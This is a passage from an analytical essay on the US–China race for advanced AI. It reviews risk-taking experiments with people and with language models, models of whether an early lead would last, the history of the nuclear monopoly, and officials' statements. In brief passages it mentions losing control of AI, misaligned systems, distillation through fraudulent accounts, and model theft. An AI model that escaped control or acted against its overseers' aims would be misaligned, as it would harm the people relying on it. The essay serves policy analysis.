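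Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected that players would be safer when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that players' attitude to risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, would affect how often they made unsafe moves. Neither prediction held. After the first round, players in both groups made unsafe moves 56 percent of the time, and their attitude to risk did not predict how often they did so.

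The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its players made unsafe moves 64 percent of the time. The difference from the 60 percent group may not come from the lower risk alone, because South Africans made up 69 percent of the new group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference in unsafe moves was not significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

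### Whether being behind led to unsafe moves

The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players, which the researchers ran after their predictions failed. In the fullest regression, after a round in which both players had been safe, players with a bigger lead made fewer unsafe moves (a coefficient of −0.296 per step, p = 0.048). A player with an otherwise 50 percent chance of making an unsafe move would have a 43 percent chance if one step further ahead and a 57 percent chance if one step further behind.

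This result depends on how the analysis is set up. Without the player's first move in the regression, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant (p = 0.113). If position has to have the same effect whatever the players did in the previous round, the coefficient turns slightly positive, though not significantly so. Even in the fullest regression, adding up the coefficients gives a different direction depending on the player's own last move:

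| Previous round | Coefficient per step of lead | Chance of an unsafe move one step further ahead, if otherwise 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | −0.30 | 43% |
| Only the rival unsafe | −0.08 | 48% |
| Only the player unsafe | +0.17 | 54% |
| Both unsafe | +0.21 | 55% |

More than half of players' moves were unsafe, so both players moved safely in fewer than half of the rounds. In the other rounds, falling behind was weakly linked to taking risks, or was linked to taking fewer.

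A player's position results from earlier choices, which makes any estimate of the effect of falling behind hard to interpret. Unsafe moves carry a player forward, so people who make many of them tend to end up in the lead, and this could hide a real effect. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would have avoided the problem.

The rival's last move was a better predictor of whether a player would make an unsafe move. For a player who had just played safe and would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance of making an unsafe move, an unsafe move by the rival raised that chance to 65 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that players were defending themselves, because staying safe while a rival gains speed puts a player at a disadvantage. However, in a regression that gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient for the rival's move falls from 0.61 to 0.28 and just misses statistical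 significance (p = 0.057). Part of the pattern may therefore come from some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race.

If people do copy their rivals' risk-taking, a race can become dangerous even when no one is far behind. This would fit the models in which a state holds back only if it expects its rival to do the same.

### A prize that never changed and a floor under the loser

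The player ahead took the whole prize in every group, so the experiment cannot show whether the winner-take-all rule caused the unsafe moves. Players might have made them for the extra points in each round or to keep up.

The loser was also safe from setbacks, and an unsafe move earned 1.4 points more than a safe one, whatever the rival did. A player so far behind that they were sure to lose could therefore make unsafe moves in every round and collect the extra points without gambling.

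With a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player could even expect more points from losing than from winning. Suppose Ann makes an unsafe move in all nine rounds of a race, and Ben does so in every round except the first. Ben finishes half a step behind and keeps 0.6 + 8 × 2 = 16.6 points. Ann wins with 118.4 points but has only a 10 percent chance of keeping them, so she can expect 11.8. If Ben had matched her in the first round as well, they would have tied and each could have expected 6.8. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that it can be safer to stay behind on purpose.

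A laggard could not protect itself this way from a shared disaster. If Ann's setback also wiped out Ben's earnings, he could expect only 1.7 points from finishing second. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a race in which one side's failure ruins both.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in the same two-player race and compared them with the people in the original experiment.

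| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | between 73% and 83% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

People differed from one another much more than copies of the same model did. A clustering program found eleven common patterns in the games' sequences of moves. People produced all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's into two.

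Some language models also reacted more sharply to the risk than people did. Fernández Domingos and Han had built a model of a population in which higher-earning strategies spread. Pham and colleagues report that its main version predicts unsafe moves 99 percent of the time at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 98 percent at 60 percent and 2 percent at 90 percent. People's share of unsafe moves fell only from 64 to 56 percent. Claude Opus 5 behaved more like the prediction, making almost only unsafe moves when the risk was low and almost none when it was high.

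Whether falling behind mattered depended on the model and its instructions. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, it made them more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). As with people, the higher rate among leaders may be because players that make more unsafe moves get ahead. Without such a description, GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe moves between 84 and 87 percent of the time in every position.

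Changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-loving version raised the share of unsafe moves by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, the correlation between attitude to risk and unsafe moves was close to zero.

A model may also choose a move without correctly working out its consequences. Pham and colleagues tested for this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent. The seven models in the table may have been much better at these calculations.

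These results are mainly relevant to governments that might use language models to rehearse a crisis. In the same situation, one model might recommend caution and another a gamble, and the wording of the prompt could affect the advice more than whether the country was ahead or behind. The results are not evidence about how governments would behave, since a language model has no country to lose and a sentence in the prompt can reverse its choices.

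### Experiments that changed the prize

Economists have tested the effect of the prize more directly in tournaments that have nothing to do with AI. Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2016), in *Grind or Gamble?*, had groups of three compete for a total of 360 Danish crowns. Each player could pay to raise their average score (effort) and pay separately to make the score depend more on luck (spread), choosing between 0 and 30 units of each. The researchers divided the same money in four ways:

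| Prizes for first, second and third | Shape of the payoff | Predicted effort | Predicted spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360, 0, 0 | Convex | 30 | 10 |
| 210, 120, 30 | Straight line | 18 | 0 |
| 150, 120, 90 | Straight line | 6 | 0 |
| 180, 180, 0 | Concave | 18 | 0 |

A wider spread of outcomes makes both first and last place more likely. When the winner takes everything, coming last is no worse than coming second, so a wider spread is worth a sacrifice. Under the other three schemes, the extra risk of coming last cancels or outweighs the extra chance of coming first.

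As predicted, players chose a wide spread of possible results when the winner took the whole prize, and a narrower spread when the prize was shared. The differences between the schemes were smaller than the theory predicts, partly because players were slow to adjust. Players did not put in significantly more effort under the winner-take-all scheme, and they liked it least.

This is good evidence that a convex payoff encourages risk-taking, but it does not apply directly to two rival states. All the players started level, so the experiment did not test what laggards do. With only two players, there is no middle place to reward. Giving the loser a share makes the prize smaller, which discourages a gamble only if the gamble costs something, as spread did in this experiment.

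Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012), in *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, compared a winner-take-all prize with ordinary pay. They gave 280 Norwegian students 100 units in each of nine rounds, and the students chose how much to put into a lottery. It paid a profit of 2.5 times the stake with probability 1/3 and otherwise lost the stake. Some students kept whatever they earned. Others competed in groups of three, in which the student with the highest total won 600 kroner (about $108) and the other two got only a fee of 50 kroner for taking part. The average amounts invested were:

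| | Students keep their earnings | Winner takes all |
|---|---|---|
| Choices and results every round | 49.2 | 59.9 |
| Choices and results every third round | 59.1 | 54.7 |

The winner-take-all prize increased risk-taking by about a fifth when students chose and saw results every round, but not when they did so only every third round. The researchers had not expected this, and they suggest that students disliked trailing and feared falling too far behind in a block of three rounds. In the version published two years later, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2014) report only that students in tournaments tended to take more risk when they got results more often.

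### What trailing players did

Position had a larger effect than the prize. In the tournaments with results every round, leaders invested 47.2 units on average and trailing students invested 68.2. With results every third round, a similar gap appeared at the end of the contest (54.8 against 77.2). Leaders invested more in the middle rounds, but the difference was not significant. Who was ahead depended largely on the lottery, so these results are better evidence about the effect of falling behind than the results of the AI race experiment.

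But the lottery had a positive expected return, so trailing students were not gambling for resurrection. Investing 60 units raised a student's expected total by 10, as well as widening the spread of possible totals.

Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, had pairs of players choose between a safe and a risky strategy. They varied how far ahead one player was and how closely the results of the two players' risky strategies were correlated. A risk that both players share does not help the one behind catch up. The players mostly behaved as the theory predicts, and those behind tended to take more risk.

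Falling behind can affect the kind of risk people take as well as the amount. In an experiment by Dijk and colleagues, students who had fallen behind preferred investments with a small chance of a very large gain, while leaders preferred the opposite. Eriksen and Kvaløy describe mixed evidence from outside the laboratory on whether mutual funds that do badly in the first part of a year take more risk in the rest of it.

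### Risks that people take without a good reason

Some players would have gambled whatever the prize. *Gambling in risk-taking contests* (Embrey, Seel and Reiss, 2024) used a gamble that lost on average. Each player watched a number that started at 15 and moved up or down by one every quarter of a second, with a fall more likely than a rise. Players could stop at any time, and whoever stopped at the higher number won €1.50.

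Waiting lowers the average result but can raise the chance of winning. If the rival stops at 15, a player who waits for 16 may well reach it, and losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little. Many players waited, but they behaved much the same way when the researchers removed the contest, even though stopping at once was then the best choice. Embrey and colleagues conclude that the contest was not the only cause and that some players seem to enjoy the risk. Players could not see their rival's number, so the experiment does not show how people act when they learn they are behind.

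In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) designed a contest in which gambling could only hurt a player's chances. In each of 15 rounds, 192 students started with 100 units each and could bet any number of them in a lottery with a 20 percent chance of winning. The student with the most units at the end of the round won a cash prize. With two players, a student who bet nothing would have an 80 percent chance of beating a rival who gambled.

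Students still bet 17.8 units on average with two players and 36.7 with four. When the researchers told groups of four how many units the latest winner had, the average bet rose to about 50, whether the lottery paid 4 or 10 times the stake. By the last round of the two-player contests, 75 percent of students were betting nothing, so most had learned to avoid the mistake. A government that watches others win by taking risks might draw the wrong lesson in the same way, but it would have no practice rounds to learn from in a race between two states.

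### From volunteers to governments

In all these experiments, volunteers at worst earned little or nothing beyond a fee for taking part, and none could lose their own money. They therefore had a form of limited liability, which makes them more like the owners of the failing firm than like a state.

The researchers also decided how bad defeat would be (e). In the Norwegian tournaments of 2012, a student who gambled and lost got the same 50 kroner as one who played safe and lost, so e was exactly 1. In the AI race example, e was about 0.86, because Ben kept 16.6 points in defeat, while a successful win was worth 118.4 and a setback left him with nothing. The tournaments suggest that people often take more risk when defeat leaves them little to lose. They cannot show whether a government would see defeat by a rival that way, or whether it would be right to.

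Experience and concern for status may also affect how much risk players take. Embrey and colleagues describe a study by Kirchler and colleagues in which finance professionals took more risk when they competed for a prize and also when they were only shown how they ranked. Students took more risk only when there was a prize. If political leaders are more like the professionals, they might gamble to avoid second place even when coming second would do them little harm. In that study, however, taking more risk also raised the average return.

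Players in the AI race game also chose alone and had two minutes for each move, whereas a government can take months, consult experts and negotiate with its rival. Such deliberation might prevent the careless bets that students made, but it would not remove a leader's personal reasons for gambling. The direction of the effect is therefore more likely to carry over to states than its size.

A closer test of the winner-take-all argument would give randomly chosen players a head start, vary how much of the prize the loser keeps, and make one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings. None of these experiments combined all three.

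## Whether an early lead in AI would last

A state that is behind in the race may be wrong to expect that the winner will take everything. To have a decisive strategic advantage, the leader needs a lead that rivals cannot close and the ability to use it to dominate a rival that resists.

### How a small lead could grow

The usual argument for a lasting lead is that AI will speed up AI research. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead when its AI makes its research four times as fast. By the time the laggard reaches the same point, the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in 28 months at the old pace. The laggard then speeds up too and stays seven months behind, but the difference in capability is now four times as large. If each advance speeds up research further, the difference keeps growing. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, cites an estimate that automating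 AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast.

The leader could also spend its earnings from AI on chips, data centres and power plants, which would let it train better systems and run more copies of them. A lead built on this kind of investment can last. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) are sceptical of a lasting lead in AI, but they accept that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and know-how that rivals cannot get from a published paper.

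Neither mechanism by itself would let the leader dominate a nuclear power. The leader's AI would also have to find and destroy the rival's nuclear weapons, disable them by cyberattack, or create a defence that could stop them.

### RAND's model of a growing lead

In a study for RAND, an American research organization, Tobias Sytsma examines when an early lead in AGI would grow and when it would fade. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which the leader's gains lead to further gains, so that the follower cannot catch up soon enough to matter.

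The model tracks the gaps between two economies in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in the hardware that runs it. Some versions add a gap in other capital, such as factories. Together these determine the gap in income. In the simplest version, hardware is plentiful, investment adjusts quickly, and the leader's initial head start is over. The first two gaps then change each year as follows:

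Change in quality gap = a × quality gap + β × use gap

Change in use gap = ρ × quality gap + b × use gap

The gaps are logarithms, so doubling a gap turns a twofold lead into a fourfold one. The number a is negative if rivals catch up by copying, and positive if better AI helps its owner build still better AI. The number b is always negative, because the follower can imitate the leader's uses of AI and the leader eventually runs out of new ones. β measures how much developers learn from wide use, and ρ measures how much better AI encourages wider use. The lead fades if both of these hold:

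a + b < 0 and a × b > β × ρ

Suppose a and b are both −0.2. With no other feedback, each gap halves in about three and a half years. If β and ρ are 0.1, halving takes about seven years. If β and ρ are 0.3, the gaps double about every seven years, even though rivals copy as fast as before. A lead can therefore grow even if AI does not improve itself. But if a is positive, a × b is negative, so the second condition fails and the lead grows however weak the other feedbacks are.

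A hardware shortage slows this growth because the leader cannot run all the AI it wants. But the leader can use its higher income to buy more hardware than the follower can afford, and then the shortage slows the follower more.

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges in 4,000 simulated races. The leader had a head start of between 3 and 24 months, and each race covered 20 years. These are the results for the shortest and longest head starts:

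| Head start | Investment adjusts | Lead fades | Lead grows, but stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slowly | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 3 months | Quickly | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |
| 24 months | Quickly | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded. In the races where the lead grew but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader ended up only about 30 percent richer on average.

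### Why these shares are not probabilities

The shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, above all the range for *a*. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which built self-reinforcing AI progress into about 62 percent of the races from the start. The shares therefore don't show that a leader has roughly an even chance of becoming a hundred times richer than its rival.

Of the 2,024 races that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had self-reinforcing progress (a positive a). About 78 percent of the races with self-reinforcing progress reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent (82) of the roughly 1,500 races without it. Someone who accepted all the other ranges would therefore expect a hundredfold gap about 13 percent of the time if they put the chance of self-reinforcing progress at 10 percent, and about 70 percent of the time if they put it at 90 percent.

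The upper limit of 0.50 for a is a rough guess. It assumes that AI makes software progress four times as fast and that a quarter of the extra speed stays out of rivals' reach. If only a tenth stayed out of reach, a would be about 0.2, and the quality gap would take about three and a half years to double on its own, instead of a year and a half.

Sytsma presents the model as a way to compare mechanisms, not as a forecast. The model assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely and that nobody loses control of it. It also keeps the strength of each feedback fixed for 20 years. If catching up became easier as the gap widened, a lead that grows forever in the model could instead level off at a large size.

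Sytsma also used the model to simulate a follower that waited until the leader was five times richer, then tried to cut off the leader's chips and slow its research. The strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases where AI progress was not self-reinforcing, but in only 12 percent of the cases where it was. A government that expects AI to improve itself therefore has more reason to act early, even if that expectation is wrong.

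### Whether AI progress is speeding itself up

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single index of AI capability. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared in September 2024. After that, the best score on the index rose by a steady 14 points a year. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year.

If AI were making AI research faster and faster, the line should eventually curve upward. But AI could still be helping if the line is straight, because each advance may be harder than the last and AI may be keeping the pace up. The index also has no natural unit, so a steady rise in points could be accelerating progress by another measure.

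AI progress may have sped up in 2026. Epoch AI found that from January to May the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would take about seven months to build up, rather than four. Either the best models were improving faster than before or a few large jumps had opened the gap. Neither would prove that AI was responsible, because companies were also spending more on computing power.

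Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improving AI would produce a lasting lead. They point out that each further gain in AI has required a larger increase in computing power, and they expect hardware, industry and electricity to limit progress. Unless the gains were exponential, a rival would catch up once its own AI began to improve itself.

Katzke and Futerman argue that such rapid progress would also leave little time to develop methods of controlling AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a state that lost control of its AI would have no decisive strategic advantage.

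### How far China is behind the United States

On Epoch AI's index, every model to take the lead since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI puts Chinese models an average of seven months behind over that period, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, had placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and thought the gap was widening.

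The gap can change quickly. In October the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). A commentary on a Chinese news site reported that releasing the model publicly would cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3 (佘, 2026, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*). But *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that by 4 December Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, although it had reached the level of an earlier American model within 93 days.

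The apparent size of the gap also depends on the test. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a Stanford finding that the top American and Chinese models were only 2.7 percent apart. Three months later, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, scored 32.2 percent on a test of cyberattack ability, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, compared 17 tests and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The private results are probably a better guide, because developers can prepare a model for a public test.

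China has therefore stayed within about a year of the United States without overtaking it. A lead of that size would be small in most industries, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it might also be too small in AI to let one state dominate another, because that could require a system many generations ahead of the rival's. The lead would become large enough only if something like the fourfold speed-up above lengthened it.

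### How rivals catch up

A leader often helps its rivals just by succeeding. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, it kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that racing ahead can speed up competitors instead of leaving them behind.

Rivals can also train their models on answers from the leader's models, a method called distillation. The American company Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If Chinese progress depended mainly on such copying, American companies could widen their lead by preventing it. 佘 considers Kimi K3.1 Pro evidence against this dependence, because Moonshot improved its model after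 American companies had strengthened their defences. But one model is weak evidence, since Moonshot could have collected the data before then.

Theft could close a gap even faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, of which only the fifth would stop the most determined attacks by a powerful state. They place AI companies at level two or three and doubt that any could reach level four or five within months. But theft closes a gap in software much more easily than a gap in hardware, because a state that stole a model would still need chips to run it. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, it could run roughly a tenth as many copies.

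If copying and theft both failed, sabotage or an attack on the leader's data centres could still keep its lead from becoming decisive.

### What nuclear weapons would still prevent

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even a large and lasting lead might not let one nuclear power dominate another. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous. Similarly, AI could make a country far richer without enabling it to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

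To escape this limit, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombers and destroy them almost simultaneously. If there were 100 targets and the leader had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, it would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9 percent per target, there would be about a 10 percent chance that at least one target survived, and a single surviving missile could destroy a city. The leader could not rehearse such an attack, so it would have little idea how accurate its estimates were.

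The rival could make the task harder with decoys and command systems cut off from outside networks. A state can also get around missile defences by sending nuclear weapons by other routes. Russia, for example, has been developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

Fearon calls some of these judgements guesses, and they assume that the rival has time to respond. A sudden breakthrough might leave the rival's weapons vulnerable for a time. Fearon thinks few leaders would gamble on a surprise attack even then, but accepts that the temptation could be dangerous in a crisis. Elsewhere in Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage warn that even a mistaken fear of being disarmed could lead a state to attack.

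Nuclear weapons make the conquest of China or the United States very unlikely, but they would not protect markets or alliances. Fearon accepts that better AI could help a state take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear power did not consider vital. A nuclear-armed state that fell behind in AI could therefore lose a great deal, but it would probably survive.

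### Why adoption may matter more than invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have gained lasting economic leads by spreading technologies through their economies, not by inventing them or dominating new industries. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, which many industries can use.

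In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry and dominated the production of synthetic dyes. The United States nevertheless became the leading economy, which Ding attributes to the spread of machine tools and standardized parts through American manufacturing. America had fewer outstanding scientists than Germany but trained many mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan's success in consumer electronics and memory chips led many Americans to fear that it would overtake them. It did not, and Ding argues that this was because American businesses adopted computers more widely, helped by a larger supply of people trained to use them.

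If AI follows this pattern, the first state to build AGI would not automatically gain the most from it. A laggard with better training and businesses more willing to adopt AI could still gain more, and it would have decades to do so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite related work in which Ding and Allan Dafoe use the history of such technologies to argue that advances in AI are unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Armies would still have to manufacture weapons in large numbers and learn to use them.

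Some leads have lasted for generations, as America's advantage from spreading new technologies did. In RAND's model, a lead in the use of AI can grow just as a lead in its quality can. AGI might also break the historical pattern. Engineers had to be trained to install electricity, but AGI might do much of the work of adapting businesses to AI. A country that had AGI first could then spread it faster than any earlier technology, although factories and power lines would still take time to build.

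### The American nuclear monopoly

Between 1945 and 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. This lead seemed more likely than most modern leads in technology to be decisive.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, although American intelligence had considered 1953 the most likely date. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had given Soviet agents the design of the plutonium bomb. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had also shown that nuclear weapons worked, much as the release of o1 later confirmed that reasoning models worked.

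The United States did not use those years to dominate the Soviet Union. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States supplied the city by air until the blockade ended in May 1949. The monopoly may have discouraged Soviet forces from shooting at the aircraft, but it did not make the Soviet Union leave Eastern Europe or stop building a bomb.

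An early lead is decisive only if the leader can and will use it before it fades. The American nuclear monopoly was not decisive, partly because the arsenal was small. In mid-1948 the United States had about 50 bombs, none of them assembled, and about 30 aircraft equipped to drop them. A nuclear attack might not have defeated the Soviet Union, whose army could have responded by invading Western Europe. Some Americans called for a preventive war, but President Truman rejected the idea.

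The American nuclear monopoly is an imperfect test of claims about AI. A nuclear bomb cannot design a better bomb, so the American lead lacked the self-reinforcement that produces most of the extreme results in RAND's model. But an AI lead could be easier to lose through theft. The Soviet Union still needed scarce uranium and enormous factories after it had the American design, while a state that stole an AI model could start using it at once if it already had the chips.

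### Haste at the Mayak plutonium works

A state that is behind acts on what it expects, so the US nuclear monopoly could have led to dangerous haste even though it didn't last. The Soviet Union started its first plutonium production reactor in June 1948 at Mayak, in the Urals. By January 1949 the reactor's metal tubes were corroding, and the operators had to empty it. The country didn't have enough uranium to replace the fuel, so workers removed the radioactive pieces by hand for reuse. Reactor workers received an average of almost one sievert of radiation that year, nearly 50 times the usual annual limit today.

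Mayak also poured liquid radioactive waste into the Techa River, and about 28,000 people lived in villages along its banks. In 1957 a waste tank exploded after its cooling system failed, and the fallout forced thousands of people from their homes.

Fear of the American bomb clearly contributed to the hurry. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put the secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme. Stalin reportedly told its leaders that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power and that a Soviet bomb would remove a great danger. But the historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), concludes that Stalin did not expect an early war and mainly feared that the United States would use the bomb to extract concessions. This fear of being bullied for some years is much milder than a belief that the first state to get the bomb would rule forever.

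Other causes help explain the Soviet safety record. Most of the waste entered the Techa in 1950 and 1951, after the Soviet test had ended the American monopoly. By then the Soviet Union was hurrying to build up its arsenal, and its government had long shown little regard for workers' lives. The United States, which was ahead, also endangered people near its plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State. In December 1949 it deliberately released radioactive iodine there in a secret experiment, without warning nearby residents.

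The Soviet Union also avoided the kind of technical gamble that a winner-take-all race rewards. Its scientists had designed a lighter and more powerful bomb, but for the first test they copied the American one because they knew it worked. They tested their own design in 1951. This makes sense for a state that would gain most of what it wanted by catching up. Soviet leaders accepted great danger to workers and villagers to save time, but they avoided risks that might have delayed the bomb.

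## What American and Chinese leaders believe about winning

Whether or not an early lead would last, governments will act on what they expect, and the laggard's expectation matters most. Suppose that when both states are careful, the leader finishes first 90 percent of the time and the laggard 10 percent. By skipping safety work, the leader could raise its figure to 98 percent, or the laggard could raise its own to 40 percent. A hurried system that finishes first causes a shared disaster 20 percent of the time. If the rival stays careful, each state can expect the following, on the scale where a win is worth 0, defeat −e and a disaster −1:

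| Cost of defeat (e) | Leader careful | Leader hurries | Laggard careful | Laggard hurries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.18 | −0.20 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.81 | −0.62 |

The leader does better by being careful in both rows. The laggard should be careful if it expects defeat to be mild and should hurry if e is above about 0.27. A change in belief can therefore lead only the laggard to gamble.

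The leader's belief matters once the laggard hurries. A careful leader then finishes first only 60 percent of the time. Hurrying too would restore its chance to 90 percent but raise the total risk of disaster from 8 to 20 percent. The leader gains from hurrying if its own e is above 0.5. A leader that believes the winner takes everything also has reason to protect its lead in other ways, such as keeping advanced chips from its rival.

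China is behind the United States in building the most capable models, so its leaders' beliefs about winning are the main concern. They are also harder to establish than those of American leaders.

### Telling belief from bargaining

Governments talk about AI to rivals, voters, companies and legislatures, and they want something from each. A government that sees AI as an ordinary technology may still talk about a race because it wants to secure funding or defeat a regulation. One that expects the first country to build AGI to win everything may talk about cooperation because it hopes its rival will slow down.

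The best evidence that a government holds the winner-take-all belief is an action whose drawbacks it would not accept without that belief. Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer thinks a government is as likely as not to hold the belief. If 80 percent of governments with the belief would publicly declare a race, and 60 percent of those without it would too, a declaration should raise the observer's estimate only from 50 to 57 percent. If 40 percent of believers but only 5 percent of non-believers would take over their country's largest private data centres, a takeover should raise the estimate from 50 to 89 percent.

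### American officials

The White House published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", in July 2025. As Arbel and Tokson note, the plan makes "dominance" its primary goal and compares the contest to the space race. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem, meaning the companies, products and users that depend on its technology, would set global standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". The first state to build AGI would not automatically gain these advantages.

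David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, defined the goal in terms of market share. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, quotes him as saying that America wins if 80 percent of the world uses its technology and loses if 80 percent uses China's. In such a contest, a losing country still gains by moving from 20 to 30 percent of the market, so it has less reason to gamble than it would if all losing outcomes were equally bad.

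Other officials describe defeat in harsher terms. Vice President Vance warned that if America paused for safety, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. This comes close to the belief that defeat would leave America with little left to lose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, ordering the armed forces to adopt AI, argued that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", in which an AI system does not fully share its users' aims. In the example above, the state that is ahead has no reason to accept such a risk unless its rival is already hurrying. Hegseth may think the American lead is too small to rely on, or that the risk is small.

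President Trump's remarks leave the same doubt. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that when a journalist asked him on 13 September whether the industry should slow down, Trump said he wanted to keep the lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins". The phrase leaves unclear what the loser would lose. Trump also said that critics were warning of "things that won't happen". A president who thinks a disaster is very unlikely will want to go fast even if he thinks defeat would be bearable.

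In October Trump set up an AI task force to keep America ahead. According to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), Trump wrote that many people consider superintelligence bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet. Both spread to many countries, so the comparison suggests enormous gains rather than a single winner. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, so the task force's name doesn't show that he expects machines to surpass the best human minds. The White House says China agreed at a summit in September to use the term too.

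### Company heads and commentators

The clearest American statements of the winner-take-all belief come from outside government. In the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI would soon automate AI research and superintelligence would quickly follow. He thought a lead of a year or two could then bring a military advantage as decisive as the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. He also wanted the United States to have a comfortable lead so that it would have time for safety, which is how a leader with this belief should reason.

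Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made a more guarded version of the argument. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei wrote that if China could not get millions of advanced chips, the United States and its allies might for a time be the only ones with the most powerful AI, and that they might turn this into a lasting lead because AI can help build better AI. According to Semafor, Amodei argued in a January 2026 essay that democracies must outpace autocracies but move carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

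Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026 and warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also slowed development that month and said competitive pressure did not justify recklessness. A slowdown is better evidence of what leaders believe than an essay, because a company gives something up by slowing down. Leaders who slow down can still believe that winning matters a great deal, as long as they think their company's lead is large enough to give up some of it for safety.

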